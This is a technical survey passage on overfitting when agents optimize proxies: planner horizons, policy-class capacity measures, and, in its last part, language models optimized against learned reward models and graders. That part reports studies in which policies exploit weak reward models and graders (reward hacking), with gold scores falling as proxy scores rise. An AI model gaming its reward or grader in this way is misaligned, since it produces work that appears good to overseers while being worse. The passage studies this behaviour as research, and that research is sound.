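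- *Near γ = 1 it contains almost every policy.* Take the state with the highest reward and another state whose best reward is lower. Pick any policy for the remaining states. Then imagine an environment where following that policy leads to the better state forever, and any other action leads to the worse state forever. For a patient enough agent, the permanent difference outweighs any immediate reward, so the policy is optimal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two states differ by 0.1 per step, any γ above 0.91 is patient enough.

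The last construction leaves the agent's action free in all but two states. The class therefore grows to at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

The theorem depends on the rewards being fixed. If they could vary along with the transition probabilities, any policy could be optimal at any γ, including zero.

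### A bound with two terms

Jiang and colleagues then bound the regret, measured from the worst starting state. Let γₑ be the evaluation discount factor, Rmax the largest reward, n the number of samples for each pair of state and action, and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret ≤ Rmax·(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax/(1 − γ)²)·√(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n))

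The left-hand term of the sum, the *horizon term*, is the most that an agent can lose by ignoring distant rewards, and equals Rmax times the difference between the two horizons. The right-hand term, the *estimation term*, comes from applying the supremum argument to the policies' estimated values. It contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice because a longer horizon makes values larger, and so harder to estimate, and also lets the error in each step accumulate over more steps.

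Suppose a problem has 10 states, 2 actions, rewards of at most 1 and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, and we allow a 5% chance that the bound fails. With 50 samples per state-action pair, a planning discount factor of 0.9 and at most 1,024 policies, the horizon term is 90 and the estimation term is 200·√(13.6/100), or about 74. The resulting bound of 164 is vacuous, because even an agent that earned nothing would lose at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

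| Planning discount factor | Horizon | Bound, 50 samples per pair | 50,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 163.8 | 92.3 | 90.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 7,380 | 233 | 52.2 |

The table uses one policy for the top row and 1,024 for the others. As one would hope, the bound is lowest at a short horizon when there are few samples and at a long horizon when there are many. But the size of the policy class contributes little to this pattern. If just one policy could ever be optimal, the figure of 164 would fall only to 142. Lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 100 multiplies the estimation term by 10,000 through the factor 1/(1 − γ)², but only by about 1.4 through the number of policies.

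The theorem about policy classes is correct, but it explains only a small part of the trade-off in the bound, because most of the trade-off would remain even if the horizon had no effect on which policies the planner could choose.

### The U-shaped loss

To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to five of the states, with random probabilities, and average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. For each MDP, they generated 1,000 datasets of 5 trajectories, and as many of 10, 20 and 50, with each trajectory ten random actions long. They estimated a model from each dataset, planned in it with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and evaluated the resulting policies in the real MDP with a discount factor of 0.99.

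In the MDP presented as typical, regret fell as the planning horizon grew, reached a minimum well short of the full horizon, and then rose. More data lowered regret at every horizon and moved the minimum towards longer horizons. Across all 1,000 MDPs, the average best discount factor increased with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65 even with 50 trajectories. That corresponds to a horizon of less than three steps, while the true horizon is 100. Nearly all the MDPs individually showed a positive relation between the amount of data and the best discount factor.

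Another experiment measured both proxy and true value, using 2 to 20 samples per pair and known rewards. As γ rose, the chosen policy's value in the estimated model kept increasing, as expected, since planning at the full horizon maximizes that value. The policy's true value rose at first and then fell. Past the peak, a longer horizon widened the gap between the two values and also made the outcome worse. This is the strong version of Goodhart's law that Sohl-Dickstein described for overfitting.

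They found a similar pattern when the model was accurate but the search was not exhaustive. UCT is a planning algorithm that samples futures from the current state and builds a search tree from them. On a benchmark in which a robot explores a map for valuable rocks, they ran UCT with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sampled futures per decision. The robot always earned the most reward with an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

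Jiang and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that uses Rademacher complexity and doesn't assume known rewards. In this version, each policy defines a function that maps the outcome of an action to the reward received plus γ times the policy's value from the next state. The Rademacher complexity measures how well the best of these functions can match coin flips. Jiang and colleagues estimated it on 10,000 random MDPs. On average, it rose steadily with γ and fell with more samples, although they did not prove that it must always rise with γ.

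This measure changes the meaning of "capacity". Its class contains all 1,024 policies at every γ, and a longer horizon raises the complexity by spreading their values apart. At γ = 0 the next state's value has no weight, so all the policies give the same function and the complexity is zero. Near γ = 1, values can approach 100 and policies can differ by large amounts. This spread seems closer to what drives the regret than the number of policies does, but calculating the values requires the real transition probabilities.

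### Right direction, wrong size

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) named this problem *planner overfitting* in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The term means that planning tailors behaviour to the errors in a learned model. They repeated the experiment with random MDPs and again found the U-shape at 5 to 50 trajectories.

They also estimated how many policies can be optimal in practice. For each discount factor γ, they kept the rewards fixed and drew random transition probabilities until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The count grew gradually with γ, roughly as 11e^γ − 10, which is 1 at γ = 0 and about 20 at γ = 0.99. Close to γ = 1 the theorem guarantees at least 256, but most of those policies are optimal only in contrived environments that random draws almost never produce. Each planning calculation stopped after ten rounds,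 so the count at long horizons may be too low. Using the smaller count in the earlier example lowers the bound from 164 to about 152.

With these counts, Arumugam and colleagues report that the bound is lowest at γ = 0 for fewer than about 50,000 samples and at the full horizon for more than about 900,000. The upper figure agrees with the formula if δ is 1%. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because the formula's minimum moves away from γ = 0 at roughly 100 samples per pair and has reached a horizon of about 25 steps by 50,000. Either way, the thresholds are far higher than real planners need. Fifty trajectories of ten steps provide about 25 samples per pair, and with that much data the best planners already look further ahead, although the bound is still lowest at γ = 0.

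The bound is even less accurate about the size of the loss. In the plots from Jiang and colleagues, average regret never exceeds 5, while the bound for comparable amounts of data is above 99 at every horizon. Even after about 900,000 samples per pair, when the formula first favours the full horizon, its value is 50. The bound correctly ranks situations by how far ahead it is worth planning, since more data justifies a longer horizon, but it doesn't usefully estimate how much an agent will lose or which horizon to use.

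### Noisy policies and narrow networks

The supremum argument doesn't involve horizons. Arumugam and colleagues prove a version of it for any restricted class of policies, with the approximation error added to the bound. This suggests that other restrictions should work as well as a short horizon, and the researchers tried two of them.

One was to plan for *epsilon-greedy* policies, which take a random action with probability ε and otherwise the planned one. The noise makes it harder for a plan to closely fit the model's quirks. In the random MDPs, intermediate values of ε worked best, and the best ε fell as the data increased. The results were almost a mirror image of those for the discount factor. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that noise may simply be another way to shorten the horizon, because a chain of partly random actions has less influence on the distant future. Their bound on the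 value lost to noise is again very loose. With γ at 0.99, it allows a loss of up to 92 out of a possible 100 when 10% of actions are random.

The other restriction was on the policy's form. The researchers tested it in Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to touch down gently using three thrusters. They trained a small neural network to predict the craft's motion from 40,000 recorded episodes of 200 steps each, then trained policies inside this learned model. Each policy was a network with one hidden layer, between 1 and 2,000 units wide. Averaged over 40 runs, wider policies kept doing better in the learned model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the real environment.

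This is the clearest case in the section of a larger option class producing a wider gap and a worse outcome, since the horizon and the data stayed the same. But a wider network can represent more policies and may also be easier to train, so that the same training procedure finds higher-scoring ones. The experiment doesn't separate the availability of options from the strength of selection among them. Some of the predictive network's errors probably came from its limited form, since it had only two hidden layers of 32 units. Adding more records to the 8 million steps already available would not have removed those errors.

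### Structural risk minimization

If both a small class and a large one can be costly, an agent needs a way to choose the size. The classic proposal is Vapnik's *structural risk minimization*:

1. Before seeing any data, arrange the options in a sequence of nested classes, each containing the one before it.
2. Find the best-scoring option in each class.
3. Subtract a penalty from its score that grows with the capacity of the class and shrinks with the amount of data.
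4. Pick the option with the highest score after the penalty.

Joseph, Velez and Roy (2018) applied this to policies in *Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*. They avoided fitting a model because a model that minimizes prediction error can still lead to an arbitrarily bad policy if it has the wrong form. Instead, they scored a policy by piecing together artificial episodes from recorded steps. Starting from the initial state, they found the recorded step closest to the current state and the policy's chosen action, moved to where that step had led, and repeated, using each recorded step only once. They then subtracted two penalties from the score, one for the mismatch between the pieces and one for the capacity of the policy class.

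For the capacity penalty, they needed the complexity of the policies combined with the environment, as in the earlier results on simulation. They had assumed little about the environment beyond continuity, so they did not know the VC dimension of this combination and instead estimated its Rademacher complexity from the data.

The policies were weighted sums of bump-shaped functions, and each class was defined by a cap on the size of the weights. In a simple test with five caps from 0 to 0.5, an agent had to stay near the middle of a line while noise pushed it around. A learner that always searched the largest class did badly with little data. The penalized learner avoided these early losses by starting with a small class and moving to larger ones as data accumulated. It also did better with little data at balancing a pendulum and pointing a camera at an intruder.

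These last two tests each had only two classes, one with a cap of zero. A policy whose weights are all zero does nothing, so the method was choosing between doing nothing and searching the full class. Waiting was a good choice, but the tests don't show whether the penalty could pick out a good class if there were others with intermediate caps.

Planning horizons also form a nested sequence, since raising γ only adds policies. But an agent that took its penalty from the two-term bound would choose γ = 0 in all of the experiments with 5 to 50 trajectories, because the bound has the right shape but the wrong size for balancing one kind of loss against another.

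Jiang and colleagues got better results from cross-validation. They split the recorded steps into three parts, planned with two of them, and scored the plan in a model estimated from the third, rotating the parts. At each dataset size, the discount factor chosen this way had a regret close to that of the best fixed value they compared, whereas no single fixed value did well at every size. But a policy's value in a model built from a small validation set is biased, because it isn't a simple average of the records, and short-sighted policies may look better than they are.

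The same approach works when the agent has to learn the rewards too. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) study agents that infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. They derive a bound with nearly the same two terms, where n is now the number of recorded expert decisions. In four tasks, they used cross-validation to choose the horizon along with the rewards, and the results supported an intermediate horizon when demonstrations were scarce.

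### Bounds that use the structure of the environment

Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that the earlier bounds are loose because they ignore the structure of the MDP. For example, the horizon term assumes that a short-sighted agent could miss the largest reward at every later step, which is impossible in many environments. If a shop's recommendations today don't affect who visits tomorrow, the agent loses nothing by looking only one step ahead.

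Their bound uses three features of the environment:

- The *action variation* measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state.
- The *value-function variation* is the largest difference in optimal value between any two states.
- The *Blackwell discount factor* is the point above which raising γ no longer changes the optimal policy.

Suppose the Blackwell discount factor is 0.99 and the agent plans with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose also that switching actions moves at most 10% of the probability from some next states to others, and that optimal values under the 0.9 discount factor differ by at most 0.5 between states. The loss from planning over too short a horizon is then at most 4.1, whereas the older bound is 90.

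In the new bound, the loss from the inaccurate model has two parts. One has the same form as the loss from short planning and is at most another 4.1 in this example. The other is ten times the regret that the inaccurate model causes when both planning and evaluation use γ = 0.9. If that regret is 0.1, the bound on the total loss, including the loss from short planning, is about 9. In random MDPs with 1 to 50 samples per pair, the new bound was tighter than the old one in at least four fifths of cases.

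Lefebvre and Durand's tighter bound takes the regret at the shorter horizon as an input, so it doesn't determine how much data an agent needs. Most of its other inputs require the real transition probabilities. The bound also doesn't include a count of policies, so it gives less support to the idea that a short horizon helps by shrinking the option class.

They also examine agents that can't see the full state. They took 10,000 random MDPs with ten states each and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The Blackwell factor tended to fall as they merged more states, and a one-step horizon was optimal when the agent couldn't tell any states apart. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they trained 150 policies with different discount factors and amounts of sensor noise. The longest horizon was best with perfect sensors, a shorter one could do better with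 moderate noise, and every horizon failed with heavy noise. The CartPole agents learned by trial and error without estimating a model, so sampling error in a model can't explain that result.

### Horizon tests with world models

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. It usually predicts a compressed internal description of the next state, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that small errors compound over these steps, so a planner may give high values to plans that would never succeed in reality. Earlier researchers called this "hallucinating value".

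How quickly the errors compound depends on the environment. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes directions in which small errors grow exponentially, accumulate linearly, or level off. With exponential growth, the usable horizon increases only with the logarithm of the model's accuracy. If errors double at every step, a model ten times as accurate is usable for only about three more steps. Counting policies doesn't distinguish these cases.

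*HaM-World* (2026) tests the effect of the planning horizon by keeping the trained models fixed and changing only how far ahead the planner looks. The planner samples 128 action sequences, samples again around the best of them, and repeats this for six rounds. It then takes the first action of the resulting plan and starts over from the new observation.

| Simulated task | Return at the usual 6 steps | Best return | Return at 20 steps |
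|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |

The paper attributes the decline to compounding error, and the model's predictions did get much worse with distance. In Finger Spin, the prediction error was 16 times as large at 20 steps as at 3. But the planner sampled the same number of plans at every horizon, while the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon. At 20 steps, it was therefore searching a much larger class and sampling a much smaller fraction of it. Return could have fallen because the planner exploited the model's errors, or because it no longer found good plans. The plans' imagined returns would help distinguish these explanations, since such overfitting should raise them. This comparison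 gives only the real returns, unlike the Lunar Lander experiment, which reported both.

A planner can choose well despite large errors in its scores if it still ranks the plans correctly. *HaM-World* tests this by giving two world models the same 600 situations and the same 64 candidate plans in each. Its own model picked the best plan 33% of the time, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2, an established alternative. The correlation between predicted and true rankings was 0.42 for its own model and 0.26 for TD-MPC2. Average regret, which measures how far the chosen plan fell short of the best one, was 0.33 for its own model and 0.67 for TD-MPC2.

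More accurate predictions don't always give better rankings, though. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three versions of a world model for moving a point between two rooms, whose single-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions were better at reaching nearby goals. For distant goals, success ranged from 14% to 80%, and the least accurate version did best by a wide margin. The other two left the point farther from the goal than random actions would have. The comparison covers one task and one training run per version, so it shows only that such a reversal can happen.

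*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a follow-up to that work, tested whether compounding error was to blame by comparing the model's predictions with a baseline that assumes nothing moves. The model's prediction error was 7% of the baseline's after one planner step (five environment steps) and only 19% after fifteen planner steps. The planner looked only five planner steps ahead, or 25 environment steps, toward goals 100 steps away. The paper attributes the fault to the objective that the planner maximizes. A bound on sampling error in the transition probabilities doesn't cover such a fault, and a shorter horizon or more records wouldn't correct it.

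## Learning a policy by acting in an unknown environment

A planner with a learned model can score thousands of plans before it acts. An agent without a simulator or a model can score a policy only by acting, and in each *episode*, one run from start to finish, it sees the rewards along a single route. The option class therefore affects how many episodes the agent needs, as well as how misleading the best score can be.

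In the simulation results, the relevant capacity depended on both the policies and the environment, so an agent that doesn't know its environment can't calculate it. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Zeyu Jia and colleagues looked for a measure that depends only on the policy class. Their agent has to find a policy whose true value is within ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, in any environment.

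### Spanning capacity

Suppose a robot enters a maze and makes ten turns, each left or right. Every junction has its own sign, and a policy assigns a turn to each sign. The designer knows the signs but not how the corridors connect the junctions.

Assume for now that the maze is deterministic, so a given turn at a given junction always leads to the same next junction. For each step, count the combinations of junction and turn that at least one policy in the class reaches at that step. The *spanning capacity*, C, is the largest such count over all the steps and all possible ways of connecting the junctions. In general terms, it is the largest number of state-action pairs that the class can reach at one time step in any deterministic MDP. It never exceeds

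min{A^H, |Π|, |X|·A}

where A is the number of actions, H the horizon, |Π| the number of policies and |X| the number of states. There are only A^H sequences of actions, each policy reaches only one pair per step, and only |X|·A pairs exist.

Here are two classes, each with 1,024 policies:

- *One exception.* Each policy turns right at one junction and left at all the others. Until the robot reaches the exceptional junction, every policy takes the same route. The robot can leave that route at any of ten junctions or not at all, and its later turns are then fixed. There are at most 11 routes, so C = 11.
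- *One route.* In one particular maze, the corridors keep branching and never rejoin, which gives 1,024 routes. Each policy follows its own route and turns left at every junction off it. Together the policies reach every end of the maze, so C = 1,024, the most that ten two-way turns allow.

The two classes have the same size and a VC dimension of 1, but their spanning capacities differ by a factor of 93. Neither class can shatter a pair of junctions. In the one-exception class, no policy turns right at two junctions. In the one-route class, a policy can turn right at two junctions only if the second lies beyond a right turn at the first, and in that case no policy turns left at the first and right at the second.

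Jia and colleagues interpret C as the largest "needle in a haystack" that the class allows. Suppose the only reward is a 1 hidden behind one of the pairs counted in C, and each episode checks only one pair. The agent needs about six episodes on average to find it with the one-exception class and about 512 with the one-route class.

### What a simulator achieves

If the agent has a simulator that it can reset to any state it has already seen, C determines which classes it can learn. Leaving out constants, the number of simulator calls that the best method needs in the worst case lies between

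(C/ε²)·ln(1/δ) and (H·C/ε²)·ln(|Π|/δ)

The lower limit comes from the haystack, with noisy rewards at the C pairs. The upper limit comes from trajectory trees in which the agent simulates only the branches that some policy in the class would follow, so each tree needs at most H·C simulator calls.

In the ten-turn maze, a tree takes at most 65 calls for the one-exception class, but the full 2,046 for the one-route class. The 530 trees that were enough for a thousand elevator policies would take about 34,000 calls for the first class and 1.1 million for the second. Both searches have the same guarantee about the gap, because the guarantee depends on the number of trees and on ln|Π|, while spanning capacity affects only the number of calls per tree.

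### Cost of learning and size of gap

Finding a good policy and avoiding an inflated score are different problems, and either can be hard when the other is easy. If the employment agency searched all possible rules, it could get a perfect score from a useless programme. Yet the spanning capacity would be only 2, because each rule makes a single two-way choice per applicant (H = 1).

The noiseless haystack is the opposite case. An agent with 100 episodes and the one-route class misses the reward about nine times in ten. It then picks a policy that scored 0 and is worth 0, so the gap is zero, but the regret is 1, the largest possible.

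When the number of trials needed to try every route and the expected gap both grow, the number of trials grows much faster. If the routes are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, going from 11 routes to 1,024 requires 93 times as many trials but only about doubles the expected gap, from 1.59σ to 3.25σ.

For infinite policy classes, Jia and colleagues replace ln|Π| with the Natarajan dimension. Their upper bound multiplies this dimension by the spanning capacity C, while their lower bound divides the dimension by H and adds C. Since both bounds include the dimension, spanning capacity supplements VC-type measures but can't replace them.

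### Acting only from the start

Without a simulator, the agent begins every episode in the initial state. If the environment is deterministic, the agent can still return to any state by repeating the actions that led there, so the bounds in terms of C still hold.

They fail when transitions are random. Jia and colleagues construct an environment with 2^(2H) combination locks, about a million for H = 10. Each episode starts the agent at a random lock. For a small fraction of locks, following the best policy throughout yields a reward with probability 3/4, and any wrong action lowers this to 1/2. For all the others, the probability is 1/2 whatever the agent does. Because the states are labeled at random, the agent cannot tell whether it has already made a mistake.

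An agent with a simulator can return to the same lock until it has worked out the combination. Without a simulator, it is unlikely to see any lock twice unless it runs an exponential number of episodes. It therefore has to learn about the policies from different locks, but the policies in this class differ in so many states that the agent can learn little about the others from data collected with one.

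If the required accuracy is ε = 2^(−√H), there is a class whose spanning capacity C is at most about 2^(√H·log H), but for which every method needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H. No polynomial in C, H and 1/ε grows that fast. The proof uses a random construction to show that such a class exists, but doesn't give an explicit example.

### The sunflower condition

Jia and colleagues add a second condition to rule out classes like this. A class is a *sunflower* if there is a small core of policies and each policy in the class has a short list of special states, between visits to which it behaves like some core policy. The agent can then run the core policies, use their episodes to score the whole class at once, and collect extra data from the special states that policies often reach.

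The one-exception class fits this description. Its core has 11 policies. One always turns left, and each of the other ten turns right at every junction on one step. Each policy in the class has only one special state, its exceptional junction.

If the core has K policies and no list has more than D states, their algorithm needs on the order of

(1/ε² + H·D⁶·C/ε⁴)·K²·ln(|Π|/δ)

episodes, leaving out constants and smaller logarithms. This is polynomial in everything that matters, but large. For the one-exception class with ε = 0.1, it is about 1,300 times the comparable figure for simply taking random turns and averaging over the episodes that agree with each policy. The new guarantee becomes the better of the two only at about 26 turns.

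A policy class with the sunflower property can still be impossible to learn quickly. The one-route class has a core of one policy, "always turn left", and ten special states per policy, but its spanning capacity is 2^H. The sunflower property and a small spanning capacity are together enough for fast learning, though Jia and colleagues could not determine whether the sunflower property is necessary. Li, one of those researchers, still listed the number of episodes needed without a simulator as an open problem in the 2025 thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*.

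### Cut-offs and the policy eluder dimension

The employment agency's one-way cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1, but as policies they have the largest spanning capacity possible. Suppose the signs in the maze are numbers, and each policy turns right at any number above its cut-off. The first sign can be a number near the middle of the range, and the second can be a quarter or three quarters of the way along, depending on which way the robot turned. If the signs continue this binary search for the policy's cut-off, then after ten turns 1,024 policies with different cut-offs will have reached 1,024 different places.

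Linear policies with only two features therefore have a spanning capacity of 2^H, as does any class that contains them, which would include most neural networks. With a simulator, a moderate number of trajectory trees is still enough to score these linear policies reliably, but exploring every state they could reach may take exponentially many steps. Spanning capacity can't distinguish between most of the policy classes engineers use, because so many classes reach the maximum.

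*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization* (Mou, Wen and Chen, 2020) proposed a different measure, the *policy eluder dimension*. Roughly, it is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which knowing the correct action in all the earlier ones never determines the correct action in the next. One of the paper's examples amounts to a maze in which every sign has twenty lights. Each policy picks a subset of the lights and turns right if an odd number of lights in that subset are on. There are 1,048,576 policies, but the eluder dimension is only 20, because the correct turns at twenty independent signs determine the correct turn at every other sign.

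Either measure can be larger than the other. The lights class has a spanning capacity of 1,024 over ten turns. The one-exception class has a spanning capacity of only 11, but its eluder dimension is about 1,000, because learning that one junction is not the exception leaves the others uncertain. Jia and colleagues prove that the spanning capacity C is at most 2 to the power of the eluder dimension for policies that treat a state the same way at every step. However, Li reports a later result by Hanneke that the eluder dimension is at least log₂|Π|, so this bound is never tighter than the number of policies.

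The method of Mou and colleagues needs a number of simulated runs that grows only linearly with the eluder dimension. This is possible for the lights class, despite its large haystack, because they assume that the class contains the optimal policy and that, in every state, the best action beats any other action the class allows by some minimum amount. A haystack violates the minimum-difference assumption because, after one wrong turn, nothing the robot does makes any difference, which leaves it no right answers to learn from. In deterministic environments, the method needs neither the simulator nor the minimum difference, but it still requires a single optimal policy.

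### Easier environments and better information

C describes the worst environment, so an agent might do better in an easier one. The relevant measure is *coverability*. At each step, every state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy in the class reaches it. Coverability is the sum of these probabilities at the step where that sum is largest. If turns had no effect on which junction came next, coverability would be at most 2, however many junctions there were. Jia and colleagues prove that a class's spanning capacity equals its highest coverability in any environment.

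Li proves that an agent can't always take advantage of low coverability, even with a simulator. In some settings, coverability stays constant as the horizon grows, but every method needs a number of samples that scales with C, which is exponential in the horizon. Methods that learn the values of actions can exploit low coverability, but they start with more knowledge, a set of candidate value functions that includes the right one.

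Expert advice can also remove the dependence on C. Suppose the agent can ask an expert how valuable each action would be in the states it visits. If the expert's policy is in the class, the data required grows with ln|Π| instead. If the expert's policy is outside the class, the agent may again need a number of samples proportional to C, even if the class contains a policy that does equally well.

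### Is a larger haystack a stronger search?

Spanning capacity arguably measures availability. It counts how many different situations the policies could bring about at one moment, which neither the length of a list nor a VC dimension does. But it doesn't depend on how many episodes the agent runs or how well it uses them, so it doesn't measure selection or capability.

With a fixed budget, an agent searches a larger set of routes less thoroughly. Suppose the maze contains no real reward, only a faulty sensor that gives a score of 1 for reaching a worthless spot, and every other score is correctly 0. With 100 episodes and the one-exception class, an agent can try all 11 routes, so if the fault lies on any of them, the agent will find it and choose a policy with a gap of 1. With the one-route class, the agent tries less than a tenth of the routes and usually misses the fault, so its expected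 gap is about 0.1. The class with the larger spanning capacity therefore has the smaller gap here, unless the agent has enough episodes to search most of the maze.

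## Optimizing a language model against a learned reward model

A language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text. It reads a prompt and writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and nobody can look up the true value of any of them. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of responses, then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which response a person would prefer. Its score is the proxy Û. Developers then use best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning to raise the score.

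### A gold model in place of people

Measuring the gap requires the true value as well, and paying people to judge every response that a search turns up would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of the people:

1. A *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters defines the true value of every response.
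2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scores higher as better.
3. A smaller reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learns from 90,000 of these labels and becomes the proxy.
4. A search raises the policy's proxy score. The gold model scores the results, but the search never uses those scores.

All the networks came from the GPT-3 series, so the numbers are now history, but researchers still use the design.

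One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

Single prompts are erratic like this, but the averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. With the starting policy's average set to zero, the gold score is

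Best-of-n: U = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: U = d(α − β ln d)

where Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. They had chosen the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

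The proxy score kept rising after the gold score peaked, so the gap between them kept widening. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. If the proxy's errors had been independent normal noise, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

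### Do larger policies have wider gaps?

If capacity drives the gap, larger policy networks should have larger gaps. A network with 1.2 billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 19.2 billion possible settings, so ln N is about 13 billion. Suppose each policy's score has a normal error with standard deviation σ. Under the finite-class bound, the expected gap is then at most about 163,000σ for this network and 365,000σ for one with 6 billion parameters. These figures are far too large to be useful, but their ratio at least gives a prediction that the larger policy could have more than twice the gap.

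Gao and colleagues compared policies of these two sizes against the same proxy. The gaps between proxy and gold scores were almost the same, and the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization. A second comparison with a much larger proxy gave similar results. As they acknowledged, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but newer studies have tested more sizes.

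Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak grading model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each response against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked the grading. Of the criteria that the weak grader newly marked as satisfied, all three panel models rejected about 39% at the first checkpoint. By the end of training, this share had risen by about 25 percentage points at all three policy sizes. The weak grader's final scores were similar across sizes, but the panel's were higher for the larger policies, so the overall gap between the two sets of scores, if anything, narrowed with size.

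In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a case where policy size did seem to matter. They trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. At each step, a judge model with 4 billion parameters picked the better of two stories, and a gold model with 32 billion parameters rated the results. When the judge reasoned in writing before its verdict, the largest policy's gold rating peaked around step 130 and the next largest's around step 320. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 steps. This pattern is consistent with larger policies finding the judge's weaknesses sooner, although the largest policy also had the highest peak. When the judge gave its verdict immediately, larger policies got higher gold ratings.

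In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models exploited the reward less. But even the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward, had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

A larger policy can have a similar gap, decline earlier, or exploit its reward less. Comparing policies by parameter count is a crude test of the effect of capacity, because a larger network also starts with better responses and may learn faster from the same feedback. But the gap did not widen steadily with policy size in any of these studies, although the finite-class bound allows it to. Proxy quality had a much clearer effect. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with a stronger grader, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 21% and did not trend upwards.

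### The fixed-class objection

A more basic objection is that capacity stays constant while a single network trains, but the gap changes. The developer chooses the architecture before training, so every policy the network could represent is already in the option class at the first step, and the class's size, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity don't change. In the medical experiment with the weak grader, the 7-billion-parameter policy's share of wrongly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65%. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Capacity was the same at both steps, so the developer couldn't have used it to decide to stop at step 200.

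Capacity is not very useful even as an upper bound on optimization power, because the bound here, 163,000σ, is so loose.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to best-of-n sampling. For each prompt, the n sampled responses can be treated as the option class, whose capacity, ln n, rises as the search continues. This works because the sampling doesn't depend on the scores, as with the employment agency's fifty random rules. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to decide what to try next, so it has no set of options drawn independently of the scores.

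### Optimization power in bits

The alternative is to measure the selection that a search has actually carried out. The AI-alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to do this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the outcome that the search achieved, find the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, and count how many times you would have to halve 1 to get that fraction:

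Optimization power = log₂(1 / fraction at least as good)

An outcome in the top thousandth has about 10 bits of optimization power, and one in the top millionth has about 20. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates this using a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. An outcome then has two bits if there was a one-in-four chance of an outcome at least as good under the default distribution.

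"At least as good" can refer to the proxy or to the true value, and the two readings give different numbers of bits. In the earlier example where true values and errors both had a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of a thousand options had an average score of 4.58 and an average true value of 2.29. A score of 4.58 is in the top 0.06% of scores, which is 10.7 bits. A true value of 2.29 is in the top 1.1% of true values, which is 6.5 bits. By this measure, the difference of about four bits is the selection that went into the error.

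Commenters on Yudkowsky's proposal compared two optimizers that reach equally rare heights, one by walking up a single hill and the other by finding the highest of many peaks. The second seems more powerful, but the proposed measure assigns both the same number of bits. Yudkowsky replied that this difference concerns effort, and that he was measuring only how small a target the search had hit. Another commenter complained that the measure doesn't include the number of trials.

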